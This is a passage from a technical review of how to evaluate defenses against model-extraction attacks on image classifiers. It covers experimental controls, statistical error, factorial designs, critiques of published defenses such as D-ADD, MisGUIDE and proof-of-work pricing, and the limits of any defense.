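This is easy with defenses that keep the two parts separate. In *D-ADD*, researchers only have to override the threshold comparison. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's defense, they would set the gradual switch so that attack queries get only false answers.

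The outcome is known in advance for some responses. If the provider blocks flagged queries or answers them with random labels, a perfect detector leaves the attacker with no useful information, so the attacker can do no better than the no-target baseline. The experiment is more informative for responses that may still carry information, such as distorted probabilities that keep the top class.

Writing R for retained gain,

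R(real detector) = R(perfect detector) + [R(real detector) − R(perfect detector)]

The first part is the gain that the response lets through, and the bracket is the extra gain that survives because the real detector acts late or misses queries. In the attack with the 30% baseline, 92% of the gain survived the real detector. If the copy scored 35% under a perfect detector instead of 74%, only 10% of the gain would survive, and the company should look for a better detector. If the copy still scored 72%, 88% of the gain would survive, and the company should change the response.

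A detector can fail because it raises the alarm too late or because it misses some of the attacker's queries. To tell these apart, the researchers can let the real detector examine the whole series of queries before they release any answers. If the copy becomes much worse under this rule, it had learned mostly from answers released before the alarm. The provider could not use the rule with ordinary customers, who expect an answer at once.

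### Removing answers at random

A detector may miss exactly the images that are most useful to the copy. To test this, the researchers train one copy on the images the detector missed and another on an equal number picked at random from the attacker's queries, both with the target's real answers. If the detector flagged 4,500 of 5,000 queries, each copy trains on 500 images. The two copies should be about equally accurate if only the number of leaked answers matters. If the copy trained on the missed images is clearly more accurate, the detector is missing the more useful images, and its detection rate overstates how well it protects the target.

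The filter that *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* tested on Caltech-256 would be a good test case for this comparison. It failed to flag 37% of ImageNet pictures, so an attacker who sent 5,000 of them would still get answers for about 1,850. Many of those 1,850 pictures probably resemble Caltech-256 images, and the comparison would show how much that resemblance improves the copied model.

Class balance can also affect accuracy. Gwilliam, Teuscher and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Comparison*, trained bird classifiers on two sets of 3,500 photographs each from CUB-200. One set had between 15 and 20 photographs per species, and the other had between 5 and 30. Accuracy was almost four points higher with the more even set. If a detector's misses cluster in a few classes, the copy could therefore be worse than it would be after random removal, even if each missed image is useful. Comparing the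 misses with another random sample that has the same number of images per class separates the effect of balance from the effect of the images themselves.

When the provider falsifies answers instead of withholding them, both copies should train on all 5,000 images. For one copy, the real detector selects which answers to falsify, and for the other, the researchers falsify the same number at random.

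### Targets with the same accuracy

A classifier for ten classes is usually more accurate than one for a hundred, and accurate targets tend to be easier to copy. Researchers who vary the number of classes without correcting for accuracy can't tell which of the two changed the result. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk et al.) has a similar problem, because its three targets differed in architecture or pretraining as well as accuracy.

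Researchers can match the targets by early stopping, checking each target's accuracy on held-out images during training and stopping when it reaches the chosen level. If the 100-class target ends at 76%, they stop the ten-class target at 76% too. In their review, Oliynyk and colleagues recommend something similar for comparing attacks, that a new target should perform about as well as the one in the earlier work.

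However, early stopping also reduces overfitting, and an overfitted target is harder to copy, so the ten-class target might be easy to copy because its training was short. To check this, the researchers can also match the accuracies by training the ten-class target to the end on fewer images, which tends to increase overfitting. A conclusion that holds for both kinds of target is unlikely to be a side effect of either training method.

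### What published experiments have separated

The closest published example concerns language models. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks and ten defenses, mostly with 1,000 queries. For defenses that alter the answers, they collected clean answers to a fixed set of queries, made altered versions and trained a fresh copy on each set of answers. The queries and the training were the same, so any difference between the copies beyond chance came from the altered answers.

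The results depended strongly on the attack. One defense, ADS, made the copy worse under an attack that generates its own follow-up queries but had little effect on two others. Two query detectors also recognized the attack with generated queries, but queries from a fixed collection looked much like honest ones. Testing only the first attack would have made both kinds of defense seem more effective than they are.

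Liu, Zhao and colleagues scored the detectors separately and did not use the detection results to decide which answers the copies received. Their experiments therefore can't show how accurate a copy would still be at a given detection rate. Their main comparison of attacks also leaves out the starting model's accuracy before any queries. That figure would have been useful because copies made with the simplest attack were about as accurate with 100 queries as with 10,000, so most of their accuracy may have come from the starting model.

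Each image experiment covers part of the problem. Shafran and colleagues isolated what the target's answers contribute, but they did not vary detection and complexity independently. Oliynyk and colleagues' main experiments varied many properties of the attack, but only on CIFAR-10 and without a defense. *D-ADD* has a real detector and a partial control, but its datasets differ in many ways at once.

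No image study appears to have varied detection, pretraining and complexity in combination, so the design below is a proposal. Oliynyk and colleagues point out in their review that general guidelines for evaluating defenses against model stealing are also missing.

### A factorial design

A factorial design tests every combination of several factors, so that researchers can see whether the effect of one depends on another. Four factors cover most of the explanations:

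| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Classes, all from one dataset | 10, 50 or 100 |
| Attacker's images per class | 5, 20 or 100 |
| Copy's starting weights | Pretrained or random |
| Defense | None, real detector or perfect detector |

This makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations, or cells. With five random seeds in each, the researchers train 270 copies. The no-target baseline doesn't depend on the defense, so it adds 18 cells and 90 copies. Random removal would add another 90 copies.

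All classes come from one dataset so that resolution and image source stay the same. The ten classes should be a subset of the 50, and the 50 a subset of the 100. Every target gets the same number of training images per class, and early stopping brings the targets to the same accuracy. The provider's response stays the same because a second response would double the number of defended cells.

The attacker's images should show the same classes as the honest customers' images but come from a different source. If both groups came from the same source, no detector could tell them apart.

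CUB-200 is too small for the full design. It has 11,788 photographs, about 59 per species, which the owner, the attacker and the test set would have to share. Researchers could still use it to repeat the cells that use 5 images per class, this time on full-sized photographs of species that look alike.

The size of the attack grows with the number of classes, as the next table shows.

| Images per class | 10 classes | 50 classes | 100 classes |
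|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 queries | 250 | 500 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

A detector that waits for 100 queries never acts in the smallest attack and misses the first half of an attack with 200. The results in a row of the table therefore reflect both the number of classes and the detector's delay. Two cells have 1,000 queries each, one with 10 classes and 100 images per class and the other with 50 classes and 20 images per class. Comparing them keeps the total fixed but changes the number of images per class. The researchers can also let the detector see all the queries before any are answered, which removes the delay from every cell.

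### Reading the interactions

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. For the number of classes and the detector, the interaction in retained gain is

[R(real, 100) − R(real, 10)] − [R(perfect, 100) − R(perfect, 10)]

where the numbers are class counts. Suppose that retained gain under the real detector rises from 20% with ten classes to 60% with a hundred, and under the perfect detector from 5% to 10%. The interaction is 40 − 5 = 35 points. Most of the increase then comes from worse detection, and the remaining 5 points come from a response that works less well with more classes. If retained gain rose by 40 points under both detectors, the interaction would be zero and the response would be the problem.

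If retained gain stays constant while the copy's accuracy falls, the larger task is harder to copy but no harder to defend. Readers can easily miss this in a table that lists only accuracies.

Varying the number of images per class can separate two kinds of leak. If a detector acts late, a fixed number of answers gets out first, which make up a larger share of a small attack, so retained gain should be highest with 5 images per class. If correct answers are scattered among random labels, the copy needs many images before the correct ones stand out, so retained gain should be highest with 100 images per class. If both leaks occur, retained gain may be lowest somewhere between those two counts.

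To test the effect of pretraining, the researchers should compare the baselines before the defended copies. A pretrained copy may keep a higher accuracy under the defense only because its baseline is higher. If so, its retained gain will be no larger than that of a copy with random starting weights. A larger retained gain would mean that the pretrained network learns more from the few correct answers that leak.

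### Where to start

A group that can't do 270 runs could begin with pretrained copies and 20 images per class, testing both 10 and 100 classes. With three defense conditions, that makes six cells, or 30 runs, plus ten runs for the baselines.

It makes sense to start with the 20 runs that train the undefended copies and the baselines. If the two differ by only a few points, the target adds too little for a test of the defense to be conclusive, and the group should pick a harder or more specialized task. Otherwise, the 20 runs with a real or perfect detector show whether the defense fails because of its detection or its response, and whether the number of classes matters. Another 40 runs with random starting weights would then show whether these results depend on pretraining. The group can leave the cells with 5 and 100 images per class until it knows which defense condition is worth following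 up.

### Error from the test images

A copy's measured accuracy depends on which images happen to be in the test set. If A is the accuracy and N the number of test images,

standard error = √(A · (1 − A) / N)

For a copy that scores 60%, the standard error of the score is 1.5 points with 1,000 test images and 0.5 points with 10,000. The ultrasound experiment described earlier apparently had 122 test images, so the standard error of its best copy's score was about 3.8 points.

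Two copies usually face the same test images and often fail on the same ones, so treating their scores as independent overstates the uncertainty of the difference. What counts is how often only one of them is right. If b is the number of images that only the first copy classifies correctly and c the number that only the second does, then

difference = (b − c) / N

standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

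Suppose the bird copies score 60% and 57% on the same 1,000 photographs. If we treat the scores as independent, their 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.2 points. But if only the first copy is right on 80 photographs (b) and only the second is right on 50 (c), the standard error is 1.1 points, less than half the difference. This calculation compares two particular copies, so it doesn't show whether the defense would have the same effect on the next attack.

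### Variation between seeds

Training a network involves random choices, such as the initial weights of new layers and the order of the images, which the program generates from a number called a seed. With large training sets, seeds matter little. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy did not vary much, although it was easy to find seeds that did far better or worse than average. According to *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), the accuracy of Picard's ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the best of 50 seeds beat the worst by 0.5%.

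Random seeds affect accuracy more when there are few training images. Gwilliam and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50s on CUB-200 with between one and ten photographs per species, using ten networks for each number of photographs. Accuracy could vary by several percentage points between networks that differed only in their random choices, and the spread was much smaller with ten photographs per species than with one. These are some of the closest published measurements to a small attack on a complex dataset, though the networks learned from true labels and not from a target model's answers. With so few images, a 3-point difference between two single runs, like the one in the bird example, could easily be due to chance.

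Results can be even noisier on other tasks. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted models for images and text to find objects in pictures, using few examples. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score and ranged from 12% to 43% between datasets. One of the largest deviations occurred on the dataset with the most test images, so test set size alone doesn't explain the differences. These percentages don't carry over to image classification, which is a different task with a different score, but they show that an error estimate from one dataset may not apply to another.

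Reporting only the best of several runs makes the results even less reliable. In one comparison by Gwilliam and colleagues, the training method with the lower average had the higher maximum. A seed that does well on one test set also doesn't reliably do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a 2023 experiment by Jordan in which performance on one set of test data had a correlation of only 3.1% with performance on another.

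### Variation between query samples

The attacker's choice of images also adds chance variation. Five photographs of a species may all show males in summer, or they may cover both sexes and several poses. The ten networks that Gwilliam and colleagues trained at each level appear to have used the same photographs, so the spread in their results doesn't include this variation.

How much each source of randomness matters depends on the setting. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), which deals mainly with language models, found that further training was less sensitive to data order and initial weights when tasks without images had more classes. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) notes that researchers often let one seed control both the initial weights and the data order, and that the two can interact. It is therefore better to use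 separate seeds for the query sample, initial weights and data order, and to record all three.

With S query samples and r training seeds for each, the mean accuracy has a variance of

σ²(sample) / S + σ²(seed) / (S · r)

Each of the five runs in a cell should use a new query sample as well as a new training seed. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 2 points across query samples and 1 point across training seeds. Five seeds on a single sample would give a standard error of about 2 points, while five samples with one seed each would give 1 point for the same amount of computing.

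The samples should also overlap as little as possible. Five samples of 100 images per class can share no images if the pool has 500 per class. If the pool has only 250, any two samples would share about 40 images per class, and the runs would look more consistent than they should. *Oops, I Sampled it Again* (2024) examined a related problem in few-image learning, where researchers often build many small test tasks from the same images. Of 114 comparisons that seemed conclusive under this practice, a paired test failed to confirm 12, and in one case the method that had looked significantly better was significantly worse.

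### Pairing the runs

The three defense conditions should use the same query samples, targets and training seeds, so that researchers can calculate the defense's effect within each sample before averaging. The next table continues the hypothetical case of 78% and 74%.

| Query sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended copy | 74% | 81% | 77% | 79% | 79% | 78% |
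| Defended copy | 71% | 76% | 73% | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| Difference in points | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The 95% interval for the mean difference is

mean ± t · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences and t is 2.78 for five pairs. Here s is 1.6, so the interval runs from 2.0 to 6.0 points. If the researchers ignored the pairs and compared two groups of five, it would run from 0.3 to 7.7.

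Pairing runs by seed number alone may not make a comparison more precise. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image classifier on the ImageNet-R dataset, paired by training seed. Two of them differed by 0.03 points on average, with a confidence interval from −1.79 to 1.72. The standard deviation was below 0.4 points for each version's accuracy but about 0.7 for the paired differences, so pairing widened the interval. With only three seeds, this may be chance. The interval is wide mainly because three pairs give a t multiplier of 4.30. Five pairs with the same spread would have halved its width.

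Five pairs may still be too few when the target adds little. In the attack with the 73% baseline, the interval for the drop is 2.0 to 6.0 points, which is from 40% of the five-point gain to more than all of it. Measuring the drop to within half a point would take about 40 pairs with the same spread.

The full design also risks false findings. Comparing each defended cell with its undefended counterpart takes 36 tests, and about two would look significant at the 5% level even if the defense did nothing. The researchers should specify their main comparison before the first run and test any other striking results in a new experiment.

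### Signs of a coding error

Some results are more likely to come from a bug than from the defense. If every answer is a random label, a copy trained on those answers should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the true labels or labeled test images have probably leaked into the training data. A similar check, which needs no defense, is to shuffle the real answers among the attacker's images. The copy should again do no better than guessing.

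The program should also record how many answers it changed. With 5,000 queries and a detection rate of 99%, the attacker's training file should contain 50 unaltered answers, plus any random labels that happen to be correct. If all 5,000 are unaltered, the program computed the alarms but never applied the response. If two conditions give results that are identical to the last decimal, the second run may have reused the first run's saved answers.

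It is suspicious, but not impossible, for a copy trained on a defended model's answers to outscore one trained on undefended answers. In experiments by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, a language model trained on answers with a hidden ownership signal scored 60.3%, and one trained on clean answers scored 58.3%. The signal was not meant to reduce accuracy, and the two-point gap may be due to chance. If such a gap persists with new samples and seeds, researchers should check whether the two copies had the same training settings.

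It also helps to recompute published summaries from the underlying numbers. *D-ADD* reports that the target's largest accuracy loss is below 0.1%, but its table shows the CIFAR-100 target falling from 74.53% to 74.16%. This discrepancy is too small to affect the paper's conclusions, whereas a similar error in a baseline could change them. If accuracy is 78% undefended and 74% defended, moving the baseline from 73% to 70% raises the retained gain from 20% to 50%.

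## Tests that show whether a defense works

The experiments described so far explain why one defense failed. A provider choosing a defense also needs to know whether it will still work when the attacks, datasets and customers differ from those its developers tried. Eight tests cover most of the ways published results can mislead.

| Test | False impression it can expose | What a working defense achieves |
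|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and fidelity at several query budgets | The defense works, but only at the budget tested or on one of the two scores | Both scores stay near the no-target baseline at every budget |
| A strong undefended copy | The copy is poor because of the defense, when the attack was weak anyway | A large drop from the best copy known for that budget |
| Small budgets | A high detection rate means the attacker got little | The copy stays near the baseline even if the attack ends soon after the detector's first check |
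| Complex datasets | Success with ten distinct classes carries over to harder tasks | Retained gain stays low with many similar classes |
| Honest customers with shifted images | The detector rarely bothers honest customers | Few alarms at a threshold chosen beforehand |
| Hard labels | The defense protects the target's knowledge, when it protects only the probabilities | The copy is clearly worse than one trained on clean hard labels |
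| Pretrained copies | The altered answers are useless to any attacker | Retained gain stays low for copies with a strong starting model |
| A defense-aware attacker | The defense is robust, when the attacker simply didn't know about it | The best of several tailored attacks gains little |

Each test needs the controls from the previous section, above all a no-target baseline.

### Several budgets and a strong undefended copy

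A defense can look strong against one attack and weak against another. QUEEN lowered the accuracy of the best copy of the bird model by 41 points when the attacker started from 1,000 photographs, but by only 11 when the attacker had 50,000. Researchers should therefore plot accuracy and fidelity against the number of queries, with and without the defense, which also shows how many more queries the defense forces an attacker to send. If a copy of the undefended model reaches 60% accuracy with 5,000 queries and a copy of the defended model needs 40,000, the attacker pays eight times as much. At the prices that Orekondy and colleagues cite, 40,000 queries would still cost only $40 to $80.

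A provider worried about adversarial examples should also measure how many of those made with the copy fool the target. A review by Oliynyk and colleagues lists 12 papers that report this, but the largest alteration allowed ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across those papers. Larger alterations fool a target more easily, so the results are hard to compare.

The copy of the undefended model has to come from a strong attack, and it isn't obvious in advance which attack is strongest. Raj and colleagues tried several attacks, each with 5,000 queries and hard labels, on classifiers of ordinary photographs. The table gives the accuracy of the copies for four of these attacks.

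| How the attacker chose images | CIFAR-10 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Indoor-67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.9% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 33.4% |
| Those the copy was least sure about | 47.5% | 38.9% | 13.9% | 35.8% |
| Those that cover the pool most evenly | 68.0% | 44.7% | 18.6% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus training on unlabeled images | 74.9% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 42.2% |

Choosing uncertain images made the copy slightly better on indoor scenes but 18 points worse on CIFAR-10. A researcher who tested a defense on CIFAR-10 with only that attack would start with a copy 27 points worse than the best one in the table. Raj and colleagues proposed the method in the last row, so they had a reason to tune it well, but researchers should still test defenses against the best attack, regardless of who proposed it.

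### Small attacks, complex datasets and unusual customers

The smallest query budget tested should be below the number of queries the detector needs, and the next should be just above it, because an early leak matters most when the attack is small.

Good results on CIFAR-10 may depend on its ten distinct classes. A fuller test adds a dataset with at least a hundred classes and full-sized images, and another on a specialized subject that public models don't already recognize. With a small query budget, though, copies of models trained on complex datasets can be too inaccurate to show much of a defense's effect. The best copy of a bird classifier in the table scored 20%, so even a perfect defense could not have lowered its accuracy by more than 20 points. Stronger starting models can make the copies more accurate, which leaves more room to measure a drop. With the same budget, Raj and Varma's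 copies of their best indoor and general-object targets scored about 60%.

To test for false alarms, researchers should set the threshold with one group of honest customers, then apply it unchanged to a second group whose images come from a different source. HODA's false positive rate rose sharply in such a test. If the defense alters answers, they should also count how many correct labels the second group loses.

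### Hard labels and pretrained copies

Distorted probabilities offer little protection against an attacker who keeps only the top class. *D-ADD* includes a test of MeCo, a defense that randomizes the target's inputs to disrupt attackers who generate their own queries. *D-ADD* reports these accuracies for the copies:

| Target | Soft labels, no defense | Soft labels, MeCo | Hard labels, no defense | Hard labels, MeCo |
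|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9% | 80.0% | 98.0% | 98.4% |
| Clothing | 87.5% | 70.2% | 73.8% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 77.3% | 89.0% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.3% | 22.1% | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| 17 kinds of flower | 64.1% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 60.5% |

On CIFAR-100, MeCo lowered the accuracy of the soft-label copy by 30 points and that of the hard-label copy by 3. Someone who tested only the soft-label attack would think the model was well protected. The two results come from different generator-based attacks, so the label type may not explain the whole difference. Researchers can isolate its effect by running the same attack twice and changing only the labels.

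A defense that ruins a copy trained from random weights may do much less to a copy that starts from a pretrained network, which can learn from fewer correct labels. A test needs more than one pretrained network, because the choice of network may also affect the result. In Raj and colleagues' ultrasound attack with randomly chosen frames, the copies scored between 62.3% and 71.3% depending on which of four networks they used. The test set apparently had 122 images, so that range amounts to 11 images and some of it may be chance.

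### Attackers who know the defense

A defense-aware attacker knows how the defense works and adjusts to it. Providers should assume such an attacker exists, because attackers can read published defenses and anyone with an account can study how a service responds.

In research on adversarial examples, many defenses stopped the standard attacks of their day, then failed against adaptive attacks, which other researchers designed specifically for them. Often the defense had only made the usual attack method malfunction and left the classifier as easy to fool as before. According to Oliynyk and colleagues, testing against adaptive attacks has since become the de facto standard in that field. They call for similar guidelines for model stealing and say that attacks by well-informed attackers are the most useful for estimating the worst case.

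How well a defense appears to work can depend heavily on whether the attacker accounts for it. In QUEEN's CIFAR-10 results, the copied model scored 10% when the attacker trained on the defended model's answers as returned, and 84% under the best attack that accounted for the defense.

A thorough evaluation includes attackers who target each part of the defense: one who tries to look like an honest customer, one who discards or repairs distorted answers, and one who trains in a way that tolerates wrong labels. It judges the defense by the best result any of these attackers achieves.

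If an attack tailored to a defense does worse than a simple attack, the result is little evidence that the defense works. *D-ADD*'s test of mixed real and unrelated images has this weakness. It also used a single ratio that favored the defense, limiting the real images to about a tenth of the number of unrelated ones. Raising the share of real images step by step would show where the defense stops working.

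### Independent retests

Few groups have retested other people's defenses against model stealing, and most of those that did were promoting an attack or defense of their own. Raj and colleagues tested Prediction Poisoning (MAD), Adaptive Misinformation and gradient redirection on a gallbladder classifier. The attacker had 5,000 queries and received hard labels. The defenses need gradients, which weren't available from the original classifier, so Raj and colleagues used a simplified version of it. They set the strength of Prediction Poisoning and gradient redirection to 0.8, and the detection threshold of Adaptive Misinformation to 0.7.

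| | No defense | Prediction Poisoning | Adaptive Misinformation | Gradient redirection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 89.3% | 80.3% | 88.5% | 86.9% |
| Copy, random images | 75.4% | 78.7% | 62.3% | 69.7% |
| Copy, uncertain images | 74.6% | 64.8% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Copy, evenly spread images | 70.5% | 72.1% | 73.0% | 79.5% |

The copy got worse in four of the nine defended cases and better in five. Raj and colleagues conclude that no defense works consistently, which the table supports. They also write that a less accurate copy usually comes with a less accurate target. This is true of Prediction Poisoning, which lowered the target's accuracy by nine points and the copies' by fewer than two on average, but it doesn't describe Adaptive Misinformation well, since that defense lowered the copies' accuracy by about seven points on average and the target's by less than one.

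Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With 122 test images, each image changes the score by 0.8 points, and the difference between two independent copies that score about 75% has a standard error of 5.5 points. Only the 13-point drop for random images under Adaptive Misinformation is more than twice the standard error, and one such result among nine could be due to chance. The retest is good evidence that these defenses don't reliably stop a small attack with hard labels, but it isn't precise enough to rank them.

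The other retest concerns ModelGuard, which distorts the returned probabilities but keeps the top class. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) claims significantly better protection against adaptive attacks than earlier defenses, with less harm to the service. *MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rival defense that uses a vision transformer to spot unfamiliar images and returns random answers to most of them. The paper compares the two defenses against four attackers who choose queries as in Knockoff Nets.

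| How the attacker uses the answers | Copy under ModelGuard | Copy under MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on them as returned | 75.1% | 15.2% |
| Keeps only the top class | 83.5% | 13.6% |
| Adds semi-supervised training | 71.2% | 17.5% |
| Estimates the original probabilities | 85.6% | 16.2% |

Gurve and colleagues don't name the dataset or the query budget for this comparison. The dataset must be CIFAR-10, because the defended target scored 93.8% and their CIFAR-100 target reached only 77.5% without a defense. It is also unclear whether they ran ModelGuard themselves, since their conclusion leaves a comparison with it to future work. The ModelGuard figures are still plausible, because Chen and colleagues, who also proposed a rival defense, found that ModelGuard lowered the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 copy by only 2 points. In the first column, the best attack scored ten points higher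 than the plain one, which shows why the choice of attacker matters.

MisGUIDE's own figures need an independent check. At the recommended setting, it is meant to answer 30% of flagged queries correctly. If the setting was the same here, an attacker with 50,000 photographs would have got at least 15,000 correct answers. Rolnick and colleagues trained a network to 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ten random labels for each correct one. Their task was easier because they used real CIFAR-10 images, but 15% accuracy is still surprisingly low for a copy. The obvious next test is to repeat the attack with a training method designed for noisy labels.

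Gurve and colleagues also compare MisGUIDE with Adaptive Misinformation, against three attacks that generate their queries. Copies scored 13% to 23% under Adaptive Misinformation and 23% to 27% under MisGUIDE, so Adaptive Misinformation protected the target better. But it lowered the target's accuracy from 95.5% to 77.2%, while MisGUIDE lowered it only to 91.8%. A milder setting of Adaptive Misinformation would have reduced the target's accuracy less and probably weakened the protection. A comparison of two defenses is fair only if it uses settings that leave the target equally accurate or covers the whole range of settings.

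Researchers who propose a rival defense benefit when the older one does badly, and researchers who propose an attack benefit when every defense does. These incentives don't make their results wrong, but they can affect how much effort the researchers put into tuning. A retest is more convincing if it uses the original code, first reproduces the original result, and then changes one condition at a time.

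### How narrow the evidence is

Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed papers on attacks. Defenses are usually tested against those attacks, so the tests have the same gaps. One gap is a strong preference for easy datasets. All but two of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10 or one of two small grayscale datasets, MNIST (digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). None attacked a vision transformer, though Raj and Varma did in a separate paper.

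Few of the attacks are directly comparable. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted them by the kind of images the attacker used, the form of the target's answers and whether the copy had the target's architecture, which gives 24 combinations. The most studied combination has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none. Same-subject images were the least studied of the four kinds, although Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that attackers are most likely to use them in practice. These images are also among the hardest for a detector to recognize.

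Attacks with few queries are also rare. Many experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, and only attacks on digits and CIFAR-10 used fewer than 100. A defense could therefore pass all the usual tests without being tested against a small attack on a complex dataset. Just 7 of the 47 papers state whether the target was pretrained.

### Measuring cost instead of accuracy

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a service that returns every answer unaltered, but only after the customer's computer solves a puzzle. The puzzle gets harder as the account's queries reveal more about the target model.

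To estimate how much a query reveals, the owner trains a group of networks on the target's training data and lets them vote on the image. If nᵢ networks vote for class i and w is the winning class, the chance that random noise of size σ would change the winner is estimated as

½ · Σ erfc((n_w − nᵢ) / 2σ), summed over all classes i other than w

where erfc is a standard function that falls from 1 toward 0 as its argument grows from zero. For CIFAR-10, Dziedzic and colleagues used 50 networks and a σ of 2. A vote of 26 to 24 gives a chance of about 24%, and a vote of 48 to 2 practically none. Divided votes count as more revealing, and they are more common for unfamiliar images.

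The service adds up these costs for each account and compares the total with that of an honest customer after the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the difference between the two totals. The puzzle is to find text that, once scrambled by a fixed mathematical function, starts with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work.

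The table gives the total time to get the answers from the CIFAR-10 target, which was 95.6% accurate.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, CIFAR-10 images | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker, CIFAR-10 images, semi-supervised | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker, CIFAR-100 images | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
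| Attacker, CIFAR-100 images | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker, generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

(The first row's accuracy is that of a copy trained on the honest customer's answers.)

This defense doesn't change the quality of the copy, so the usual scores would make it look worthless. It only increases the computing time needed to reach a given accuracy. An attacker with CIFAR-100 images needs more than 150 times as much computing time, while one with CIFAR-10 images needs only about a quarter more and gets the best copy of all. The semi-supervised result may somewhat overstate the copy's accuracy, because Dziedzic and colleagues say they took the 8,000 queries and another 8,000 unlabeled images from a test set that has only 10,000 images. But Jagielski and colleagues reached a similar accuracy with fewer queries, so the general finding is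 credible.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested two attackers designed to beat their defense. One favored queries that appeared to have a low cost, which reduced the cost of the attack but usually made the copy worse. The other knew the exact cost of each query, which no real attacker would know. It gained almost nothing, because CIFAR-10 images differ little in cost. Tests like the second are useful because they show the most an attacker could gain from knowing the costs.

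Several of the eight tests are still missing. All the target datasets have only ten classes, and the copies started from random weights. The honest customers all sent images from the target's own source, so the results don't show how long customers with unusual cameras would wait. The defense also tracks information leakage separately for each account, and Dziedzic and colleagues proposed a remedy for attackers with several accounts but left it to future work.

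### What no defense can rule out

The semi-supervised attacker shows a limit of every defense. No rule can single out an attacker who sends images from the same source as honest customers, at an ordinary pace. If the service gives customers the undefended target's answer 95% of the time, an attacker who sends 5,000 images can expect about 4,750 such answers. A network can learn from training data with far more errors than that, so the provider could prevent the theft only by making the answers too inaccurate for customers to use.

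The provider can still control how many answers each account gets and how much to charge for them. If honest customers rarely need more than 500 answers a month, a cap at that number would force an attacker who needs 5,000 to open ten accounts or wait ten months. The cap makes copying harder but not impossible, and it has the least effect on attackers who need the fewest queries.

How high the cost can go before customers leave is an open problem. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyzes the trade-off mathematically for several defenses and four kinds of learning algorithm, and examines what the defenses guarantee in the worst case against an unknown attacker. But Zhao and colleagues judge that existing theory doesn't yet establish how hard a model is to extract under different constraints.

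*D-ADD* argues that a detector doesn't have to be perfect, because a few missed queries may not contain enough information to make an effective copy. Its results support this for attackers with unrelated images. On CIFAR-100, the detector missed almost 5% of attack queries at the threshold used to compare detectors, yet the copy scored only 3.2%.

The argument is weaker when the attacker has relevant images, because the detector then misses most of the queries rather than just a few. Even a few missed queries can be enough if the attacker also has many unlabeled images from the same source as the target's training data. Jagielski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 copy, for example, reached 88% with only 250 answers from the target.
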